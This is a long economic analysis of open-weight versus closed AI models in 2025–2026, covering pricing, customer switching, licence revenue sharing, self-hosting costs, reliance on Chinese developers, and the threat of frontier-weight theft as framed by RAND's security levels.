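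Demirer and colleagues also had company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50%. But most of those companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the companies were only experimenting with the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a company that used two models was often still buying from one developer. If other customers behaved similarly, few used an open model enough for it to serve as an inside option.

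Customers changed models often. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. But many of these changes were between versions of the same developer's model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and use of other developers' models barely fell. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who first tried Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. They regard this as evidence of lock-in because later groups of users left faster. However, their measure does not show whether the other 60% moved to a competitor or to Anthropic's next model.

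### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open models. For each closed model in each week of summer 2025, they looked for an open model with a higher test score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on the science test against 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Where they found such a model, they recalculated the bill as if all of the closed model's tokens had gone to it.

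They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing among several suitable open models. Total spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimate of the whole market:

$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion

One weakness of the estimate is its figure for the size of the market. Nagle and Yue started with a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which gave $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and assumed exponential growth to reach $35.1 billion for the year. That implies $26.5 billion in the second half, about three times as much as in the first. If spending had stayed level instead, the saving would be about $12 billion. Their two other methods gave larger markets, of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so the $35.1 billion figure could be too high or too low.

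The 70.6% depends on stronger assumptions. One is that a model with a higher test score is better for every customer. Another is that the open model needs the same number of tokens for the same work, which was far from true of Kimi K3 a year later. The 70.6% also depends on the assumptions that switching costs nothing and that hosts can take on several times their existing traffic at the lowest price any of them charges. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers when K3 became popular.

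Nagle and Yue are aware of most of this, and they present the $24.8 billion as the value of whatever keeps customers with closed models. Some possible reasons would make staying sensible, such as the cost of rewriting instructions for a new model or the wish for a supplier that can be held liable. Others are mistakes. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to the public. The $24.8 billion is a forgone saving only to the extent that customers stayed because they were uninformed, and Nagle and Yue could not tell how much each reason contributed.

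They also calculated how much more users of open models would have spent if those models had not existed. Buying the cheapest closed model that was at least as good would have cost them an extra $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion in total. This amount is small because few people used open models and because closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

Both calculations keep the prices of closed models fixed, so neither measures the benefit that the customer's argument is mainly about. If open models had forced OpenAI to halve its prices, neither figure would include the savings of customers who stayed with OpenAI. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold closed prices down, but they do not estimate by how much.

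### How strongly customers respond to price

To estimate that effect, it would help to know how many customers leave when a closed model's price rises. Two published figures seem to answer this, but they appear to contradict each other. Aubakirova and colleagues find that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by about 1.1%, and a 10% cut raises it by about 12%.

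The figures differ because they compare different things. Aubakirova and colleagues fitted a line to the price and use of many models. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15, yet customers used them to a similar extent. Better models cost more and also attract more users, so the line can be nearly flat even if every customer cares about price. It therefore doesn't show that Claude's users would ignore a price rise.

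Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sell the same open model, which removes differences in quality between models. The elasticity was −0.55 when they ignored which model each host was selling, −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and −1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts. The standard error is 0.22, so the true value could easily be somewhat below or above one in magnitude.

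Even −1.11 is low for a product that is supposed to be identical at every host. If customers saw no difference between hosts, a slightly cheaper one would take nearly all the business. But some hosts ran the same model more than five times as fast as others, and a host with limited hardware slows down as it gets busier. The figure also partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host automatically, partly by price, unless the customer picks one.

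The third number, and the important one for bargaining, is the share of a closed model's users who would move to an open model if the closed model's price rose. This share is hard to estimate from 2025 data because closed models' prices rarely changed. Weighted by use, they changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Closed prices also did not vary between sellers, because cloud companies generally charge the developer's price. When OpenAI cut two prices in July 2026, Amazon's cloud made the same cuts on the same day, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) records. Threatening to buy the same closed model from another cloud therefore gives a customer little bargaining power on price.

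### What changed in 2026

The balance on OpenRouter shifted sharply in the first half of 2026. Taboga estimates weekly use of the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
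| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four developers' closed models nearly tripled in the six months to July, while use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Those other models had 77% of tokens. Most of them were open, but some were closed models from other developers, so the share for open models alone was lower.

A share of tokens is also very different from a share of spending. Suppose closed models have a share *s* of tokens, and that their average price is *r* times the average price of the rest. Their share of spending is then

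*rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

The 2025 figures from Nagle and Yue fit this formula well. Closed models had 79% of tokens, at prices about six times as high as those of open models, so they should get 96% of revenue, which is what Nagle and Yue found. The same formula gives a range of possibilities for 2026.

| Closed price relative to the rest (*r*) | Share of spending with 62% of tokens | Share of spending with 23% of tokens |
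|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 77% | 37% |
| 6 times | 91% | 64% |
| 20 times | 97% | 86% |

If the price ratio was still six in July 2026, the four developers kept almost two thirds of spending with less than a quarter of tokens. Their share of spending would have fallen below half only if the ratio was under about 3.3. The actual ratio is uncertain. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost over 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but Kimi K3's price was much closer to those of closed models, and the closed developers also sell cheap models.

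Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. Taboga reports what it cost to run one standard set of tests on several models. Kimi K3's price per token was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens, so its total bill of $2,437 was only 29% lower than Sol's $3,443. A customer who moved work from Sol to K3 would therefore raise open models' share of tokens by more than their share of work.

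### The price war

By June 2026 customers were complaining about their bills. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes companies that had started sending routine work to cheap models and keeping the expensive ones for hard problems. Executives who used tools to divide work this way said the tools cut the cost of some work by as much as 95%. DeepSeek's share of AI use on Vercel, a platform that hosts web applications, rose from 1% in April to 17% in May. OpenRouter said more than 500 organisations had swapped closed models for open ones.

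The company Detail, which finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to GLM and its own models. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant for email and calendars, spent about two months exploring DeepSeek's V4, and its 25-person team built extensive tools to test it. They found it as good as Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model on their tasks, at a tenth of the price. Lindy's founder said the move had saved millions of dollars, though the company kept a stronger Anthropic model for its own programming. These are young technology companies with engineers to spare, and the people quoted were pleased with their decisions, so the cases show that switching is possible but not how often it works.

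Anthropic argued in the same report that customers should compare the cost of a finished task, since a better model may need fewer tokens. Failures also add to that cost. Suppose a good model costs $1 per task and fails 5% of the time, a cheap one costs 10 cents and fails 15% of the time, and each failure takes $20 of an employee's time to fix. The good model then costs $2 per task on average and the cheap one $3.10. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) makes the same case, estimating that a typical business task costs $2.56 to finish with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model. But the result depends heavily on the cost of a failure. If each failure cost $2 instead of $20, the good model would average $1.10 per task and the cheap one 40 cents. This probably explains why customers moved email sorting to cheaper models before they moved programming.

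The closed developers responded over the summer. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens sent and written.

| Model | Earlier or planned price | Price after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's cheapest of the three) | 1.00 and 6.00 | 0.20 and 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (mid-range) | 2.50 and 15.00 | 2.00 and 12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (strongest) | 5.00 and 30.00 | Unchanged |
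| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic's mid-range) | 3.00 and 15.00 planned from September | Stayed at 2.00 and 10.00 |

OpenAI announced its price cuts on 30 July, three weeks after launching the GPT-5.6 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 without giving a reason, as The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reports. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which it advertised as offering frontier intelligence, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

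Much of the movement in spending was between Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, another Wall Street Journal report, cites OpenRouter data on some 120,000 companies that used tools from either one. Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. Among the 70,000 customers of the finance company Ramp, which also lean towards fast-growing technology firms, OpenAI briefly overtook Anthropic in mid-September. Retool, which makes software for developers, switched mostly to OpenAI after GPT-5.6 came out, and its chief executive estimated that this cut its spending by about 20%.

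### How much of this was due to open models

Open models clearly took work away from closed ones. It is much less clear that they caused the price cuts, because competition among closed models, lower computing costs and companies' willingness to lose money would also have pushed prices down.

The pattern of the cuts fits the customer's argument quite well. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model most, where open models were good enough for many tasks, and did not cut the price of its strongest model. According to the blog post *AI model inflation*, OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.5, also cost $5 and $30, so customers who bought the flagship got a better model at the same price per token. This fits the outside option principle if those customers would not have left for an open model. But competition from cheap closed models would produce the same pattern. In Taboga's comparison, xAI's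 closed Grok 4.5 completed the tests for $640, compared with $712 for the open GLM-5.2, so OpenAI would have faced a cheap competitor even without GLM.

The timing gives more support to rivalry between closed developers. In June, before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI was already considering drastic price cuts, hoping to move before Anthropic made the cuts it expected. Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, too late to have prompted those plans. Also in July, Anthropic let subscribers keep using Fable 5 at no extra charge for longer than planned. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) describes this as a likely response to price pressure and links it to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two explanations overlap, because OpenAI may have built and priced a cheap model in response to customers moving to DeepSeek, and Anthropic may then have responded to OpenAI.

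OpenAI credits efficiency for the price cuts. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewritten low-level software cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains combine fully, they lower the cost by about 30%. That would explain Terra's 20% price cut but leave most of Luna's 80% cut unexplained. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, but it is hard to believe that they arrived within three weeks of the launch. More likely, Luna's margin was large at first or is very small now.

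A very small or negative margin would be a subsidy from investors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year in mid-2026, and OpenAI believed it could afford a price war because it had secured computing power cheaply. Chinese models' low prices may also involve subsidy, though Taboga warns that it is hard to separate the effects of public support, good engineering and commercial strategy. Customers benefit from a subsidised price but should not expect it to last.

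Some evidence could separate these causes:

- **Computing costs.** Many hosts compete to sell older open models, so the price of such a model should follow the cost of running it. If that price fell by 25% over the same months, cheaper computing would account for a fall in Luna's price from 100 to 75, and the drop from 75 to 20 would need another explanation. OpenAI's private engineering gains would not show up in this comparison.
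- **Where new users came from.** If Luna's new users in August had previously used DeepSeek or GLM, OpenAI was competing with open models. If they came from Sonnet or Gemini Flash, it was competing with closed ones. OpenRouter's records could show this for its own customers.
- **Customers who cannot switch.** Some organisations may not use Chinese models. Australia, for example, has banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems since February 2025. If open models drive private discounts, such buyers should get smaller discounts than similar buyers without a ban.
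- **Accounts.** Revenue and serving costs for each model would reveal a subsidy. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidential papers for stock market listings by June 2026, and public versions may include some of this information.

Open models probably helped lower prices for routine work, and rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic probably did at least as much to determine the size and timing of the cuts. Business customers seem to hold a similar view. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference in September credited both open models and cheaper releases from the two companies. There is little sign that open models had lowered the price of the best closed models by then.

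### Terms other than price

Customers also bargain over what a supplier may do with their data, which requests the model refuses and how reliably they can use it. Retool decided to leave Anthropic partly because of data. Anthropic announced that it would keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days for safety purposes, but almost all of Retool's contracts promised customers that their data would be deleted, so Retool never used Fable 5. Anthropic later gave some customers control over the stored data, so complaints and departures won a concession. But Retool's alternative was OpenAI, another closed developer.

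An open model gives customers more choice about data and refusals. They can keep all their data on their own servers, or choose among hosts with different policies and in different countries. Some users disliked the restrictions that Anthropic put on Fable 5, but their only option was to use another model. A company that holds an open model's weights can retrain it to change what it refuses, which customers with legitimate work in security or medicine may value.

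The clearest benefit is protection against losing access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. Windsurf makes coding tools, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. Less severe interruptions are more common. In spring 2026 Anthropic ran short of computing power, and its programming tool, Claude Code, had frequent outages.

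With an open model, a company in Windsurf's position could have moved to another host and kept the same model. It might still have lost users, since programmers on OpenRouter widely preferred Claude at the time. Reevo, which makes AI software for sales teams, dealt with the risk differently in 2026 by moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI, partly to save money and partly to depend less on any one developer.

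## Who keeps the gains when weights are free

Suppose a company pays OpenAI $100 for work by GPT-5.6 Sol and then moves that work to Kimi K3. If the switch cuts its bill by the same percentage as it cuts the cost of running a standard set of tests, the company now pays about $71. OpenAI loses $100 of revenue but saves the cost of doing the work. The customer keeps $29, and the $71 goes to the company that runs K3, which has to pay for chips and perhaps give a share to Moonshot, K3's developer. Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, argues that open weights generally move profits along the AI supply chain rather than eliminating them. How much the customer keeps depends heavily on what the open model costs, as two Chinese releases show.

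### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. A customer using the same number of tokens could have cut a $100 o1-preview bill to less than $4 by switching to R1. R1's permissive licence let anyone host it, so no seller could charge much more than the cost of renting the chips to run it.

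DeepSeek also reported training costs of only $5.576 million for its base model, excluding earlier research and experiments, and about $294,000 for a later stage of training. Stanford estimated that training cost $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, but investors had already reacted to them.

Moonshot charged much more for K3 in July 2026, at $3 and $15. That still looked cheap beside the best closed models, but the price per token exaggerates the saving, because K3 wrote about twice as many tokens as a typical model to complete the tests. The tokens it wrote cost $1,950 of the $2,437 total, while a typical model's output would have cost $945 at the same price. The table uses Taboga's figures to compare K3 with five other models.

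| K3 compared with | K3's price per written token | K3's bill for the tests | Speed of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30% of Fable's | 43% of Fable's | 2.2 times K3's |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 1.8 times |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.5 times | 3.8 times | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 5.4 times |

Even the bill is an imperfect measure of savings, because customers pay for wrong answers as well as right ones. Fable 5 and Sol scored higher than K3 overall, so a customer who had to redo the tasks K3 failed would save less than the third column suggests.

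### What the stock market showed

Share prices fell around both releases, but for different companies. Taboga compared closing prices on the first and last days of each period.

| | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
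| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

According to Taboga, R1 made investors think that AI companies would need fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. K3 was another strong model at roughly the going price, which gave investors no reason to expect lower demand for chips and was bad news mainly for companies selling similar models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models under the name Z.AI, had the highest-scoring open model until K3 arrived. MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, but they can earn money from them through their other businesses.

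This story is plausible, and Taboga calls the figures descriptive. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing chip makers and reacting to renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. General bad news can hardly explain why Zhipu fell 35% when Alibaba fell less than 1%, but news about Zhipu itself could. The January period begins four days after R1's release because commentators thought that was when investors reacted. Choosing the days when prices moved makes a large effect more likely to appear.

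The comparison has two further problems. Taboga has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so R1 might have hurt companies of their kind just as badly. And the July losses weren't consistently smaller for companies with other sources of income. Alphabet and Meta fell by more than futures contracts tied to the value of OpenAI (down 5.0%) and Anthropic (down 1.8%), although those two companies depend much more on selling AI. The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly with few buyers and sellers, so this evidence against the theory is also weak.

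Nvidia's later results are better evidence of who kept earning. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Demirer and colleagues think customers' response to price leaves little room for this in the short run. Their elasticity of −1.11 implies that if the chips needed per token and the price per token both halved, token use would rise to 2.16 times its previous level, but chip use would rise by only 8%. That elasticity also counts customers who only change hosts, so the true effect is probably smaller. New uses for AI and demand for training chips seem more likely to explain most of Nvidia's growth.

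Closed developers also kept growing. *Edition 15* of Patience's newsletter (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its revenue had risen from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Its loss to open models is therefore the extra revenue or margin it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, and buyers of that size could probably bargain hard even without an open model.

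### What customers buy besides the weights

Taboga attributes the resilience of closed developers to their complementary assets, which publishing a model's weights does not supply. A coding assistant, for instance, needs a program that assembles the model's instructions, calls other software and recovers from failures. It may also need a search system for recent information, because the weights contain nothing from after training. Somebody also has to provide the chips, keep the service running and promise to handle data properly.

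Other companies can supply some of them, however, and then they earn the money. Trust is one example. Moonshot AI provides K3 "as is" and accepts no liability if the model fails or infringes somebody's rights. A hospital that needs a supplier it can hold responsible would have to find a host willing to accept that responsibility, and the host could charge for it. Moonshot's shortage of computing power also left business for anyone with spare chips.

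Customers find it harder to move their past work, such as saved conversations and carefully configured coding tools, away from closed developers. These developers also sell families of models at several prices, so a competitor that matches the most expensive model may not match the others. Models also differ in style, so two with equal test scores may not suit the same customer equally well. A programmer may want terse answers, for example, while a teacher wants patient ones.

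The last asset on Taboga's list is private data. Google has YouTube and an index of the web, and Anthropic has records of how businesses use Claude. Every company that serves a model also sees which answers customers accept and which they correct. Releasing weights can deprive a developer of this information, because when a customer uses K3 through an American host, the host can collect it and Moonshot may not. Private data protects a closed developer less if competitors can recover much of its benefit through distillation.

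Taboga compares this to open-source software, which commercial software suppliers at first saw as a threat to their existence. Thirty years later both kinds are profitable. Microsoft offers Linux on its cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free competitor to its main product. Free software made websites cheaper to build, which increased demand for databases, hosting and support. But Taboga acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because volunteers can keep improving free software, whereas a new frontier model requires a company to pay for an expensive training run and then decide to publish the result.

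### What hosts earn and what they deliver

Open developers used to get nothing when somebody else hosted their models. Interconnected explains Moonshot's newer licence as an attempt to collect some of the hosting revenue while keeping the publicity that openness brings. The company's first model was closed and attracted little interest. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, recalls that the July 2025 licence for K2 required only that very successful products display the model's name. A year later, K3's licence also required larger hosts to reach a separate agreement.

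According to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three big American clouds earned from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August 2026. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, confirmed that it had a commercial agreement with Moonshot but would not discuss the terms, according to Reuters' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*.

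A revenue share puts a floor under the price. If it costs a host *c* to produce some tokens and the host gives up a share *s* of its revenue, it breaks even at

*c* / (1 − *s*)

If Moonshot's share is 30%, a host has to charge at least 1.43 times its costs to break even. Competition among hosts cannot remove the share, because they all owe it. The customer's argument depends on hosts selling an open model at close to what it costs them to run, and for K3 that now holds only if Moonshot's fee counts as a cost. Moonshot can still lower its own price. It released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for it, a third less than for K3. The licence conditions for hosts are the same as K3's.

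Competition also works less well if customers cannot tell what they are buying. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open models in the last three months of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts. It listed 29 hosts, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. For popular models, most advertised prices were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed and reliability varied far more. Some hosts were slow to respond to fewer than 0.3% of requests while handling over a million, and others approached 5% with less traffic. (Li and colleagues did not publish the delay that counted as slow.)

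Some of the differences between hosts could break a customer's software. When a request failed, certain hosts reported success and returned an empty answer, so the customer's program could not detect the failure. Others accepted shorter texts than the developer's own service, which makes them useless for a long contract, however cheap they are. Hosts also differed in the request formats they accepted. On average, 12.2 of the 18 hosts tested supported OpenAI's format for a given model, and only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. A company that wrote its software for Claude may therefore have far fewer hosts to choose from unless it rewrites the code that sends requests.

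Customers can save money by comparing hosts. Li and colleagues calculated that sending about 1.5 million requests for one Qwen model to selected hosts cost 4,577 yuan, against 7,355 yuan at the official price, a saving of 37.8%. For a DeepSeek model, choosing among hosts raised average speed by about 90%. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which gives them an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were equally good. A host can cut its costs by storing the weights at lower precision, which may make the answers worse, and still list the model under the same name.

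### Running a very large model in-house

A customer can avoid these uncertainties, and Moonshot's fee, by running the model itself, but the largest models need a lot of hardware. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, calls for 24 of Nvidia's B300 chips to hold the model's 2.4 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. An eight-bit version needs 16 chips, and a four-bit version needs eight. The four-bit version needs 16 chips if they are the older H200s.

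Fitting the model into memory is only the minimum requirement. In vLLM's test of the four-bit version on eight chips, a single user received 101 tokens per second, but 128 simultaneous users received about 18 each. Long documents also take up memory. The system could hold 506 requests at once when the limit was 9,240 tokens per request, but only 25 when the limit was 262,144. In its instructions for Moonshot AI's K3, vLLM recommends several machines for production traffic.

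Whether this is worth paying for depends on how heavily the customer uses the machines. Hyperstack rented out the 32 older chips for about $46,000 a month. At Moonshot's list price for K3, a typical request of 8,000 tokens sent and 1,000 written costs 3.9 cents. The customer would need to make about 1.2 million such requests a month before renting the chips became cheaper, assuming that the chips could keep up and that its engineers cost nothing. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, but its lower price raises the figure to about 1.8 million. Cheaper hosted tokens save customers money but also make independence relatively more expensive.

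For most companies, then, the alternative to a closed developer is a hosting company. Self-hosting at this scale suits organisations with steady, heavy use or data that cannot leave their buildings. Smaller models are much easier to run. Alibaba says its Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, can run on a laptop once compressed. The smaller model carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

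### Whether the supply will last

A developer can quickly reverse its policy on releasing weights, as Alibaba did in 2026. From January 2025 it sold its strongest models, the Max line, only through its own services. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* attributes the change to the success of other Chinese companies' open models and to Alibaba's wish for influence over the software that people build on AI. Companies that sold access to the model, or sold certain AI work assistants, needed a separate agreement if they took in more than $50 million over 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Three months later Alibaba released Qwen4-Max but kept the weights, and promised only smaller open models from the new series,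 according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

Customers who downloaded Qwen3.8-Max still have it, but Alibaba reports that the newer Qwen4-Max costs around 60% less per task on average, based on its own test of professional work. That saving may not matter to every customer. Li and colleagues found customers still using Qwen2.5-72B well after Alibaba had released newer versions, perhaps because they had already tested it and adapted their software to it.

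A closed model can also be cheaper than an open one. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, which is less per token than the open K3.1 Pro. A customer who cares only about this month's bill might reasonably choose it. But only Alibaba can decide who sells Qwen4-Max, so the price will stay low only as long as Alibaba wants it to or competition forces it to.

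Alderson warned in June 2026 that within a year or so developers might no longer release most of their best models. Events since then have been mixed. Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro, both with conditions for hosts. Meta, whose withdrawal had been one of his main examples, returned in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. According to Patience, it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta published it three days after releasing a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. This fits economic theory, which predicts that a developer near the frontier will give away its weaker model and try to sell the better one.

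### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

A company that moves from Claude to K3 depends less on Anthropic and more on Moonshot. Anthropic can cut off a customer at short notice, whereas a customer that holds K3's weights mainly risks losing the next version. Running K3 on American hardware also keeps the customer's data out of reach of Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence. The choice of hardware does not remove any faults or biases that came from training, so customers have to test for those themselves.

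The protection is weaker for customers who rely on a host. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the US government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which existing sanctions and trade rules could block. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, amid American accusations that it copied Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot rejects the accusations. Customers who pay Moonshot to host its current model help fund the next one, but the contract also makes it easier for a government to cut off their access.

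Having several Chinese developers to choose from helps customers less than it appears to. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of ceasing to publish strong models next year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is about 0.2%. Then add a 10% chance of an event that stops them all at once, such as an order from Beijing, which has already drafted export controls on AI. The chance of losing all five rises to just over 10%, and a sixth Chinese developer would barely reduce it. A developer in another country would help much more.

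Some of the newer suppliers outside China also have more durable reasons to publish. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more companies run their own models, however good the models become. It has published training data and methods as well as weights for some of its Nemotron models, which would help others continue the work if Nvidia stopped. Mistral still publishes its large models, although it charges companies that want to host Large 4. Meta's position is less secure, because it has no cloud business to help it earn money from Muse Spark Open, and Patience expects the free model to satisfy many of the buyers that Muse Wonder needs.

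## How well frontier weights are protected, and what has been taken

Meta could give away Muse Spark Open and still sell Muse Wonder because nobody else had Wonder's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same control for all their best models. Many security experts think this control is fragile, and that losing it would hurt more people than the developers' shareholders. Their argument has four premises:

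- Premise 1: Most of a frontier model's value is in its weights, which a thief can copy like any other file.
- Premise 2: Capable attackers want those files.
- Premise 3: The developers' defences are too weak to stop them.
- Premise 4: A theft would do serious harm.
- Conclusion: Somebody must protect these weights much better than the developers do now.

The first three premises are about how likely a theft is. The fourth depends on what the thief does next, so it could be false even if thefts were common.

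### What a thief would gain

*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists model weights first among the assets that developers must protect, because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto made a similar point about AI secrets in general. Someone who steals a chip design still has to build the chip, but software can be put to a new use quickly.

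The thief still needs hardware, and the weights lose value as newer models come out. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. On that estimate, stealing the best American model would move a Chinese developer forward by a year at most. To keep up, it would have to steal again or learn how the Americans trained the model.

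Aschenbrenner therefore lists a second asset, which he calls algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods that make training work better or cost less. These are harder to protect than weights. Few employees ever need to copy weights, but researchers have to discuss methods to do their jobs, and they take that knowledge with them when they change employers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could also see the technical details of many projects.

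Whether weights or methods are worth more depends on the thief. A developer with its own chips and researchers would probably gain more from methods, because they would improve every later model. An intelligence agency that wants a strong hacking model this month needs the weights. A company that wants to take over Anthropic's customers would gain much less from the weights than either of them. It could not openly sell the model, and it would lack the tools, support and reputation that customers also pay for. The first premise is therefore stronger for governments than for commercial rivals.

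### Attackers and security levels

The standard framework for discussing the defences comes from RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker.

| Class of attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
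| Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 |
| Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred professionals, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand professionals, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

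An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on the class of attacker. In RAND's example, an amateur trying to find and use a flaw in the software that runs a model might have less than a 20% chance of success, while the most capable states might have more than an 80% chance.

The budgets also help to explain who would try to steal a model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so stealing one in a $10 million operation would be far cheaper. A billion-dollar operation would cost more than the training, so a state would mount one only to get something it could not make itself. American limits on chip exports may give China such a reason, as may abilities that developers have not released. Daily Sabah reported that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although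 officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

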